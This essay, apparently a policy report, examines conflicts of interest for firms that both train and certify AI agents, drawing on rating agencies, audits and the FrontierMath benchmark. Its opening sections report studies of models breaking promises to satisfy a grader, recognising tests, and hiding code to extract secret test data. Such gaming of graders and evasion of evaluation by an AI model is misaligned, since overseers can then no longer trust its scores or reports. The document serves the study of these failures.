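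The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise more often if the model follows its developer's wishes, and the second should keep it more often if the model follows the grader.

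A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of what the model had learned about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. The late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the experiment's main effect was to make the model honest when it had learned that honesty would score well.

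These were internal versions of o3 without safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. But the researchers got a similar result with gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by 33 points on average, and by 86 points in versions trained to cheat on tests.

None of this involved a commercial vendor's grader, but it suggests what could happen if an agent practised on thousands of tasks with one grader and then took a safety test that used the same grader. The test would measure how well the agent had learned what the grader rewards. That does no harm where the buyer wants the same things, but the test can't reveal any differences.

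Some models also recognize that they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. They also cite findings from two other organizations. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was tracking a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests.

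A simulated shop contains many clues that the agent is being scored. An agent that has practised there for months might verify every customer's identity when those clues are present and be less careful in a real shop, which lacks them. This is a conjecture, but it points to a weakness in the four-number calculation. An outsider's simulated shop also looks like a test, so both of Agent A's scores could be too high by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other would hide the error. Only records of the agent's work with real customers would reveal it.

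### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Journalists explained that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper in which it thanked OpenAI for its support.

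*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the change and noted that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

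Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch would keep private. Epoch was still preparing this set when OpenAI announced its score. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

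Several people on LessWrong doubted that a developer's promise not to train on a test would keep the test from influencing its models. A developer that has the test can run it on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, even if no test problem ever enters the training data.

When Epoch later ran o3 itself, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, according to an article carried by BusinessGhana. This result proves little, because OpenAI may have used better tools or more computing power, and it tested o3 on an older set of 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* points out.

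The holdout results are better evidence. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. Epoch AI concluded in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI has access to and 55% of the others, but on the easier tiers it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

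This makes it unlikely that OpenAI's models have memorized the answers, but a moderate advantage is much harder to rule out. On the easier tiers, OpenAI lacks the solutions to only 53 problems, so the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap is exactly as large as Agent A's advantage, but nobody can tell whether it comes from leakage or chance. Epoch would have needed about 160 such problems for a gap of this size to be statistically significant.

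On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro did so much better on the held-out problems that those problems may well be easier. If they are, a leak could have raised its score on the other 28 without producing a suspicious gap. Epoch could test this by comparing how another developer's models score on the two groups of problems, since those models would serve the same purpose as Agent B.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now discloses near the top that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch charges for the programs that check solutions, but it commits in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity".

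### What the safeguards catch and miss

SecureBio tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, and it has examined several of OpenAI's models before release. Its published practices, which add to an industry standard called AEF-1, include most of the known defenses against leaks.

SecureBio keeps a private holdout set for its evaluations and regularly checks whether models do worse on it than on the other tasks. This works well against memorized answers but badly against familiarity with a format, which is the greater danger for a dual-role firm. If the fictional vendor kept half of its test secret, Agent A might pass 92% of the tasks in each half, because both halves are set in the shop where it practised. The vendor could then truthfully announce that it had found no sign of a leak. A holdout set also becomes less secret each time an assessor uses it, because the tasks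 usually have to pass through the developer's servers to reach the model.

SecureBio also adds canary strings to its tasks and looks for tasks that have leaked. A canary string is a sequence of characters that occurs nowhere else, so if it turns up on a website, the test file has probably leaked. Developers can use the string to filter such files from their training data, and OpenAI urges them to do so strictly. But the filter misses tasks that someone has reworded or copied without the string. It also misses practice tasks that a vendor writes from the same template, because those never contained the string.

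SecureBio withholds solutions and scoring information from firms even for tasks that aren't in the holdout set, which keeps both out of training. However, a developer that can see the tasks can pay experts to solve them, and a vendor's customer may already have bought hundreds of similar tasks with graders.

SecureBio gives developers only overall results, so they can't work out which tasks their model failed and train for those. But a developer can still use overall scores to pick the luckiest of 27 versions, as in the Arena case. Singh and colleagues therefore wanted the Arena to limit private tests, for example to three versions at a time, and to publish every score. Summary results also make safety problems harder to fix, because a developer that learns only that its agent mishandled 8% of refunds doesn't know what to repair.

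SecureBio forbids firms to train on any part of its evaluations. Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has complied, and developers may not notice that a test file has gotten into their training data. When one vendor both trains and certifies agents, a ban like this also misses the main problem, which is that the vendor can forbid customers to train on its test but still sell them nearly identical practice tasks.

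New task writers who have never seen the vendor's training tasks would help reduce the overlap between training and test. They would bring different assumptions and might include different cases, such as customers who submit forged receipts. But if they write tasks for the same simulated shop and the same grader, the agent will still benefit from having trained with both. If they also follow the vendor's writing guidelines, they may reproduce the templates used in the training tasks.

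The International Network recommends checking the grader by comparing its verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample. A dual-role firm should make this comparison separately for agents that have trained with its grader and agents that haven't. Suppose Agent A trained with the grader and Agent B didn't. If human experts overturned 10% of Agent A's passes and 2% of Agent B's, Agent A would probably have learned to exploit the grader. Experts can miss errors too, particularly when they read a polished final answer and don't check what the agent did in the database.

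A second assessor can repeat the test or write a new one. Repeating it catches mistakes and selective reporting. Epoch AI repeated developers' tests on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found no significant differences from the developers' published scores. For example, OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch got 84.5%. But if the tasks have leaked, repeating the test will produce the same inflated score.

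Detecting familiarity requires a new test with different tasks, software, authors and graders. Even then, the vendor and the outside assessor have to run the agents in comparable ways. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If only the vendor gave Agent A the more helpful setup, the effect on its score could easily be larger than the ten-point difference the assessors were trying to measure.

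## How other sales affect a rating: the evidence from credit rating agencies

If the fictional vendor fixed every leak between its training environments and its test, its testers would have a fair measure of the developer's agent, but they would still work for a company that earns $4 million a year from that developer. Credit rating agencies have been in a similar position for decades. They grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and several also sell consulting to the borrowers they grade. Researchers can compare these grades with what later happened to the debts, but nobody can yet make a similar comparison for AI agents.

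### Issuer-pays and ratings shopping

A company can borrow money by selling bonds to investors. Agencies such as S&P, Moody's and Fitch grade the bonds on a scale from AAA, the safest, down to D, which means default. One step on the scale, for example from BBB to BBB+, is called a notch. A better grade lowers the interest the company must pay. Many investors are allowed to hold only bonds rated BBB− or higher, so a one-notch difference can determine whether they can buy a bond.

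Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the company that issues a bond pays for its rating, and investors read the rating for free. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. As Becker and Milbourn explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), investors want accurate ratings, while issuers prefer favorable ones because they make borrowing cheaper.

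An issuer can also collect proposed ratings from several agencies and publish only the best, a practice known as ratings shopping. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest, just as publishing only the best of several test scores overstates a model's ability. If two agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one notch, the higher of their ratings will be about 0.56 notches too high on average. If the product is harder to assess and the errors are twice as large, the excess doubles to about 1.13 notches.

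According to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) developed a theory of ratings shopping that assumes agencies truthfully report what they find. They showed that noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop for a favorable rating. The investors harmed are those who take the published rating at face value.

### The mortgage securities of 2007 and 2008

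Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and divided each bundle into layers called tranches. When homeowners stopped paying, the lowest tranche took the losses first, so the top tranche could earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky. A bank that didn't get the rating it wanted could redesign the security, for example by making the lower tranches larger. Rating agencies advised banks on how to get the rating they wanted and then rated the result (Baghai and Becker, *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, 2018).

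Agencies were typically paid only if the bank chose to publish the rating. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's rating business, acknowledged that there was "a lot of rating shopping". The agencies also had few customers, who came back often. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals in a sample of securities made from subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). Bolton and colleagues, who cite these findings, add that Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In April 2007, an analyst at a leading agency wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

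Many AAA-rated securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The US government later sued S&P, alleging that its business relationships with banks had influenced its ratings, and S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015.

Conflicts of interest don't explain all of this. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the agency had badly underestimated the losses because of its historical data and assumptions, and an agency with no conflict could have made that mistake. But honest mistakes don't explain everything. Griffin and Tang (2009), whose study Bolton and colleagues describe, found that agencies often adjusted their own models' results before settling on a rating, and that the adjustments tended to raise it.

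### When reputation keeps a rater honest

Rating agencies have long argued that they would never sacrifice their reputation for a fee, because nobody would pay for ratings that investors no longer believed. Bolton and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when this argument holds.

In the model, an agency privately concludes that an investment is bad. If it reports this, the issuer declines to publish the rating and the agency earns nothing. If it reports that the investment is good, it earns the fee $F$. But if the investment then defaults, investors discover the lie and the agency loses future business worth $L$. Let $e$ be the chance that the agency's private conclusion is correct, and $d$ the chance that a bad investment defaults. The agency inflates the rating when

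$$F > e \times d \times L$$

For example, if the agency is right 90% of the time, a bad investment defaults 20% of the time, and the agency's reputation is worth $10 million, the expected cost of lying is $1.8 million. An agency that cares only about money will be honest if its fee is below that.

Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that bring large or repeated business, and when more investors take ratings at face value. A second agency can make inflation worse, because it gives the issuer another chance to shop for a favorable rating. They also found that an agency is more careful when it expects large future profits, as at the start of a boom, and less careful toward the end. By this reasoning, an AI vendor that expects its market to keep growing has a good reason to protect its reputation now.

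Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that concern for its reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If rating those products becomes a major source of income, the agency will sometimes be too lenient, and once it has built a good enough reputation, which can take years, it will inflate ratings every time. As evidence, they show that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before their paper.

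This finding is reassuring about a dual-role firm, which earns most of its money from something other than ratings, only if the firm would lose that other income when an inflated rating came to light. A developer buys environments because they improve its agent, and it might keep buying them from a vendor that had rated the agent too generously. The environment sales would then give the vendor a reason to be lenient without giving it much more to lose from being caught.

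Other economists are more optimistic about reputation. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2014) built a model in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, and they dispute the common claim that having issuers pay for ratings ruined the industry. Much of the disagreement is about how reliably investors find out about a bad rating. Bolton and colleagues assume that a default reveals whether the agency lied, and they acknowledge that this assumption is extreme.

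### Adding the other sales

The same reasoning applies to a firm that has other sales to protect. Let $A$ be the customer's other purchases, $q$ the chance that a bad rating loses the customer, and $p$ the chance that somebody exposes an inflated rating. Inflating pays when

$$q \times (F + A) > p \times L$$

The left side is what the firm can expect to lose by publishing a bad rating, and the right side is what it can expect to lose by inflating the rating. The fictional vendor charges $300,000 for the rating and $4 million for environments. Assume that a bad rating has a 50% chance of losing the customer, that an inflated one has a 10% chance of being exposed, that exposure would cost $10 million, and that all revenue is profit.

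| | Vendor sells only the rating | Vendor also sells environments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from an honest bad rating | 0.5 × $0.3 million = $0.15 million | 0.5 × $4.3 million = $2.15 million |
| Expected loss from an inflated rating | 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million | 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million |

When only the fee is at stake, honesty is clearly the better business decision. The environment contract reverses this, as would any such contract worth more than $1.7 million. With a $4 million contract, honesty would be the better decision only if the chance of exposure were above 21.5%.

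These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 30% of the vendor's revenue were profit, an honest bad rating would cost it about $0.65 million, and inflating the rating would no longer be profitable. But a vendor that loses a customer usually loses more than one year of sales. Over three years the loss would be about $1.9 million, so inflating would be profitable again.

The chance of exposure also depends on how much the vendor inflates the rating. Raising a "Good" to a "Very Good" in a close case is much safer for the vendor than certifying an agent that hands out customers' addresses, so small favors are the more likely problem. The condition also assumes a calculation that most testers would never consciously make. They might give the benefit of the doubt more often to a customer whose contract their colleagues were anxious to renew. The condition is therefore more useful for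 identifying where the pressure is strong than for predicting what any particular tester will do.

### Indian companies that also bought consulting

Baghai and Becker studied rating agencies that sold other services to the companies they rated. Their study is the closest test of how environment sales might affect an AI rating. Since 2010, India has required rating agencies, including the local subsidiaries of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, to disclose which issuers buy non-rating services from them, such as risk management, business analytics and management consulting. The researchers matched these disclosures with ratings of 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015. At some point, 473 of the companies had bought such services.

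The companies that bought consulting had ratings about three notches higher than others in the same industry. Most of this gap says nothing about bias, because larger and more profitable companies buy more consulting and are also safer borrowers. Baghai and Becker therefore compared ratings of the same company in the same year from an agency that it paid for consulting and one that it didn't. They estimated

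$$R_{ijt} = \alpha X_{ijt} + \beta_{jt} + \gamma_{it} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

where $R_{ijt}$ is the rating of company $i$ by agency $j$ in year $t$, and $X_{ijt}$ is 1 if the company bought other services from that agency and 0 if it didn't. The term $\gamma_{it}$ removes everything about the company that year, including how risky it really was, and $\beta_{jt}$ removes differences in how strict the agencies were. The last term is the remaining error.

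Agencies rated their consulting customers about 0.3 notches higher than other agencies did, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.43 notches. Ratings also rose with the amount the company paid. The difference grew to about one notch among companies that had conflicting ratings and had fallen just short of an important threshold with an agency they didn't pay for consulting. Baghai and Becker urge caution about this larger figure because they selected those companies partly by their ratings, but it fits the theory, since these companies had the most to gain from a slightly better grade. A pass-or-fail AI certificate also depends on a threshold, so the pressure on close cases could be especially strong.

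Over the following year, the consulting customers' default rate was about one percentage point higher than that of other companies with the same rating, against an average of 3.8% for the whole sample. This makes it much less plausible that the customers deserved their higher ratings. If an agency had discovered hidden strengths while working for a company, or if its advice had made the company safer, the customers should have defaulted no more often than other companies with the same rating. This comparison is weaker than the one between ratings because it involves different companies.

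Baghai and Becker can't tell whether the agencies favored their consulting customers or the customers learned from the consulting how to game the agencies' models. If a firm both trains and certifies AI agents, the equivalent of the second possibility would be an agent that had learned what the firm's grader rewards. The rating would be too high in either case, and a buyer couldn't tell why.

The median customer paid only 0.52 million rupees a year for consulting, or about $7,600 at the exchange rate Baghai and Becker used. The agencies provided the consulting through separate subsidiaries, kept firewalls between their rating and consulting businesses, and had to disclose the payments. A bias of 0.3 notches is modest, but it appeared despite these precautions. The fictional vendor's environment contract is more than 500 times larger than the median payment, but Indian rating agencies and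 American AI vendors differ too much for anyone to scale up the bias in proportion.

### Who pays and how many agencies compete

The rating fee can by itself push an agency to rate generously, and other sales add to that pressure. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, measured the fee's effect by comparing S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P began charging issuers in July 1974. While only Moody's charged them, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging too, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average and the gap disappeared.

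Moody's ratings are the comparison group here, much as Agent B was in the calculation of the vendor's training advantage. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected the other bonds too.

However, a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies started charging issuers, they predicted defaults more accurately and promptly, compared with investor-paid agencies. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. This is a serious objection to treating the 1974 switch as proof of bias, but it applies less to the Indian study, where the favored companies defaulted more often.

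Raters also face a conflict when investors pay them, because an investor who already owns a bond would like its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes preliminary evidence that raters favor the positions their paying clients hold, but less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. Similarly, a retailer that had already bought a customer-service agent might not want a certifier to find it unsafe.

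Becker and Milbourn tested whether competition improves ratings, as it might if investors turn to the most accurate agency. They studied the period when Fitch grew into a serious competitor of S&P and Moody's. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share was larger, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less informative about the value of the bonds.

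Ratings also became worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, according to one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Later studies disagree. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after they controlled for hidden differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, another agency, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings. These results suggest that more competition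 doesn't reliably make ratings honest, because agencies may compete for issuers by being lenient as well as for investors by being accurate.

### Rules for credit and ESG ratings

In the summer of 2008, the three big agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers of certain securities would pay for the initial analysis in advance, whatever the result. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate the rating, because it keeps the fee even if the rating is bad. The issuer can still hide a bad rating, so Bolton and colleagues also wanted agencies to disclose every rating an issuer had paid for. They warned that an agency paid in advance might do careless work, so someone would have to check it. For a dual-role firm, payment in advance would protect only the $300,000 fee, and the developer could still punish a bad rating by canceling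 the $4 million environment contract.

The SEC's main rule on these conflicts, Rule 17g-5, requires agencies to disclose and manage some conflicts and prohibits others, according to the SEC's *Rule 17g-5 Supporting Statement*. Since 2009, the rule has barred an agency from rating its own work or an affiliate's, such as a mortgage security that a bank designed after consulting the agency. Baghai and Becker knew of no other American ban on rating agencies' non-rating services.

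They also doubted that the ban changes much in practice, because forbidden advice is hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback. When an agency explains why a bank's security fell short of AAA, the bank can use that explanation to redesign the security, even though no one would call it consulting. The SEC accepted this difficulty because forbidding such explanations would have made ratings more opaque.

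A further amendment in December 2009 responded to worries about ratings shopping, according to Chapman's *Overview of Rule 17g-5*. It required the banks that arrange these securities to disclose more, so that agencies they hadn't hired could also get the information needed to rate the securities. A developer that had to give its agent to rival assessors on the same terms would find it harder to hide a bad result.

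If the SEC's ban on rating one's own work applied to AI, the fictional vendor could not certify an agent that had trained in its customer-service environments. But it could sell the developer $4 million of coding environments and still rate the customer-service agent. The ban would largely stop the vendor from judging its own work, but the vendor would have just as much money at stake.

The European Union went further with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance records. As with AI safety ratings, no single event comparable to a default would prove them wrong. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) requires providers to separate these ratings from consulting and certain other businesses. The regulation has applied since July 2, 2026, and firms already in the market had to apply for authorization by November 2, according to Linklaters' *EU ESG ratings regulation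 resources*.

In July, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, clarified which consulting an ESG ratings provider must place in a separate legal entity. *Consulting activities to investors or undertakings* (2026) gives the example of advising clients on disclosures or sustainability strategy to help them improve their ESG ratings. Advice that has little to do with the ratings does not require a separate entity. A supplementary EU regulation allows some other businesses to remain in the same firm, but staff who produce ratings must work in separate units and in their own physical workspaces.

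Under ESMA's test, an organization that rates customer-service agents would almost certainly have to separate that work from selling customer-service practice environments, since the practice helps agents get better ratings. It might not have to separate the sale of coding environments, even though a developer could cancel a coding contract just as easily. The Indian agencies sold a wide range of services, and Baghai and Becker didn't measure each service's effect separately, so their study doesn't show that unrelated sales are harmless.

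### How well the comparison fits AI

Like the agencies that rated mortgage securities, AI vendors such as Mercor depend on a few repeat customers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that leading AI developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. These conditions favor ratings shopping, because a developer that dislikes a result can often keep it private and try another assessor.

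However, a developer may not be able to leave its vendor as easily as a bank could leave a rating agency. If no other vendor's environments are as good, a developer that cancels its contract over a bad rating also harms its own agent. That vendor is less likely to lose the customer, so it could rate agents strictly. Most vendors don't seem to be in that position, given how many new companies now sell environments.

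A more important difference is that AI agents have no equivalent to the record of corporate defaults. Baghai and Becker knew which companies had failed to pay, so they could show that the favored ratings were too high. When an agent wrongly refunds a customer or reveals her address, the retailer may never notice, and it rarely has to tell anyone. The retailer may also have changed the agent's instructions or tools since the assessor tested it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluation should apply only to the version and use that the assessor examined, and developers often replace a version within months.

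Even with perfect records, a small bias would be hard to find. Suppose 4.8% of agents whose developers bought other products from the assessor had a serious failure within a year, compared with 3.8% of other rated agents. Researchers would need about 6,400 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If this difficulty reduced the chance of an assessor being caught inflating a rating from, say, 10% to 1%, the expected cost of doing so would fall from $1 million to $100,000. The $300,000 rating fee would then make inflating the rating profitable, even for an assessor that sold nothing else.

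An outsider can retest an AI agent within days, while investors may wait years to learn whether a bond was safe. A vendor that inflated a rating would therefore risk exposure if somebody repeated its tests with new tasks. This check works best for public rankings of models that anyone can use, and much less well for certificates of agents that only the developer and its chosen assessor can examine.

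Insurance claims could eventually supply part of the missing record, since an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has to find out which agent failed and how much the failure cost. If insurers published those claims with the agents' ratings and the assessors' other sales, researchers could repeat the Indian study for AI.

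## How assessors come to judge their own work: auditors and consulting bans

An assessor that sells a developer other services could lose that business if its assessment displeases the developer. Some of these services create a second conflict of interest, because the assessor later has to judge its own work. Accounting firms face this conflict when they sell consulting to a company whose financial statements they also audit (check on behalf of investors).

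### How self-review happens

The SEC's 2003 rule *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* explains that an auditor who finds an error in books kept by the auditor's own firm has two reasons to stay quiet. Reporting the error could lose the firm its bookkeeping contract, and it could also get the firm sued. A similar conflict arises if the firm installed the software that produces the client's financial records, because an auditor who criticizes errors in those records is also criticizing the firm.

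With an AI agent, it could happen like this:

1. A developer asks the fictional vendor to teach its customer-service agent to verify customers before revealing personal details. The vendor's staff decide that a name and a date of birth are enough proof, and they write 500 training tasks on that basis.
2. The agent trains on these tasks until it asks for both every time.
3. The vendor's testers examine the agent for its safety rating. One of them plays a thief who has found a customer's date of birth on social media. The agent asks for it, accepts it and reads out the customer's address.
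4. The tester has to decide whether the agent failed, although it did exactly what the vendor taught it.

An honest tester might pass the agent because it followed a rule that everyone at the vendor considers correct. A calculating tester might see the problem but worry that every developer that bought the same tasks will want a refund. It's also quite possible that no tester would think to pose as a thief. Fully separating testers' pay from sales would help only with the calculating tester.

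The SEC had already distinguished this problem from the influence of fees in its 2000 rule, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. It argued that large consulting fees make an auditor afraid to displease the client, but that some services are incompatible with objectivity however small the fee. For example, an auditor who appraised an important asset mid-year is less likely to question its value at year-end.

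### Enron and Arthur Andersen

By 1999, consulting and similar services brought in about half the revenue of the five largest American accounting firms, up from 13% in 1981. Only a tenth of the firms' revenue came from selling these services to audit clients. Almost three-quarters of audit clients bought none, so the conflict was concentrated in the rest. But the SEC heard that some firms were offering audits cheaply, even at a loss, for a chance to sell consulting.

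The SEC first favored banning some services outright but then compromised with the largest firms, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's New Rules on Auditor Independence*. The final rule restricted a few services and made most public companies disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work. *The Push for Auditor Independence* (Palmrose and Saul, 2001) criticized the SEC for trying to restructure the accounting profession.

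Enron, an energy company that Arthur Andersen audited, was one of the companies whose fees became public. The table compares the five companies with the largest audit fees for 2000, as listed in *IRRC Finds Companies Pay High Proportion of Non-Audit Related Fees to Auditors*.

| Company | Auditor | Audit fee | Other fees | Other fees as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste Management | Andersen | $48.0 million | $31.0 million | 39% |
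| Citigroup | KPMG | $26.1 million | $24.6 million | 49% |
| Enron | Andersen | $25.0 million | $27.0 million | 52% |
| General Electric | KPMG | $23.9 million | $79.7 million | 77% |
| J.P. Morgan Chase | PwC | $21.3 million | $84.2 million | 80% |

In February 2001, Andersen's staff discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that Enron's chief financial officer was also earning money from a partnership involved in the company's off-the-books deals. According to documents that congressional investigators obtained and Fox News (2015) described, Andersen estimated that its fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, decided it could manage the risks, and stayed. That October, Enron announced a $618 million loss and told analysts it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

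A court convicted Andersen in 2002 over its handling of the Enron audit, and the firm gave up its accounting licenses. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but the firm never recovered, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. Andersen had kept Enron as a client despite the risk of losing its reputation and, with it, the whole business.

Enron became the standard argument against letting auditors sell consulting, but the fees it paid don't prove that consulting corrupted the audit. General Electric and J.P. Morgan Chase spent a much larger share of their auditor fees on other services, so a regulator looking for suspicious fee ratios would have started with them. The $25 million audit fee would also have given Andersen, Enron's auditor, a strong reason to keep Enron happy. Andersen's chief executive defended the fees in testimony to Congress, according to the Los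 Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says*, which gave a slightly lower total of $47.5 million.

### What the law separated

Congress responded in July 2002 with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Section 201 forbids an accounting firm to provide certain services to a public company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
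- actuarial work, such as estimating what a company will owe in pensions
- running the company's internal audit
- management or human resources
- investment banking, brokerage and investment advice
- legal and other expert services unrelated to the audit

A ninth item allows the board that the act created to oversee auditors to ban further services.

Some bans on the list address conflicts other than self-review. The SEC derived its rules from three principles: an auditor can't act as the client's management, audit its own work, or serve as the client's advocate. For the first five services, the SEC asks whether the results will be "subject to audit procedures", that is, whether the auditor will have to check them.

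The SEC had proposed banning auditors from doing bookkeeping, valuations and actuarial work where they were reasonably likely to have to check the results. The final rule bans all five services unless it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor won't have to check the results, so an accounting firm that isn't sure can't sell the service.

Auditors may still give some advice. They can evaluate a client's controls and recommend improvements while someone else designs them. They can explain actuarial methods and assumptions to a client, but they can't produce the estimate that goes into the accounts. They can also work on software unrelated to the client's finances.

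For services that the law allows, such as tax advice, the client's audit committee generally has to approve the purchase in advance, and the company has to tell investors about it. The committee consists of board members who hire, pay and oversee the auditor, and they may not accept consulting fees from the company themselves. A developer's board could approve purchases from an assessor in the same way, but the protection would be weaker. An audit committee acts for shareholders, who rely on the accounts, while the retailers that rely on an agent's safety rating have no seat on the developer's board.

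Other rules apply to individual auditors. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit have to leave a client after five years and stay away for another five, according to Mondaq's *SEC Approves Adoption of Rules Implementing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client, the accounting firm usually can't audit that client until a cooling-off period of about a year has passed. The SEC also bars audit partners from being paid for selling other services to their audit clients. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for AI auditors who join a developer and for a developer's employees who become auditors. A new partner may notice something the old one missed, but if the firm designed the client's accounting system, the new partner is still judging the firm's work.

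The European Union's 2014 audit regulation has its own list of services that auditors can't sell to listed companies, banks and insurers they audit. It also caps what an auditor can earn from permitted services at 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. If the same cap applied to the fictional vendor, which charges $300,000 for its rating, it could sell the developer $210,000 of other products a year. Its $4 million environment contract is 19 times that amount. Even with the cap, the list of banned services is necessary, because a vendor could easily teach an agent a bad identity check for less than $210,000.

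### Did consulting make audits worse?

Opponents of the SEC's 2000 rule objected that nobody had proved consulting changed how auditors behaved. The fee disclosures let researchers look for evidence, but the researchers disagreed about what they found.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother than they are. Researchers usually estimate earnings management from accruals, the part of a company's profit that it hasn't received or paid in cash. For example, a company that reports a profit of $10 million but took in only $7 million in cash has accruals of $3 million. If researchers would expect $2 million for similar companies, the remaining $1 million is a possible sign of manipulation.

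Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged this result. A company that is doing unusually well or badly tends to have unusual accruals even if its accounts are honest. When they adjusted for companies' performance, most of the link disappeared.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested whether consulting fees made auditors more lenient toward companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the next year is supposed to say so in the audit report, which companies want to avoid. The researchers found no evidence that the companies that paid the most in consulting fees received fewer of these warnings.

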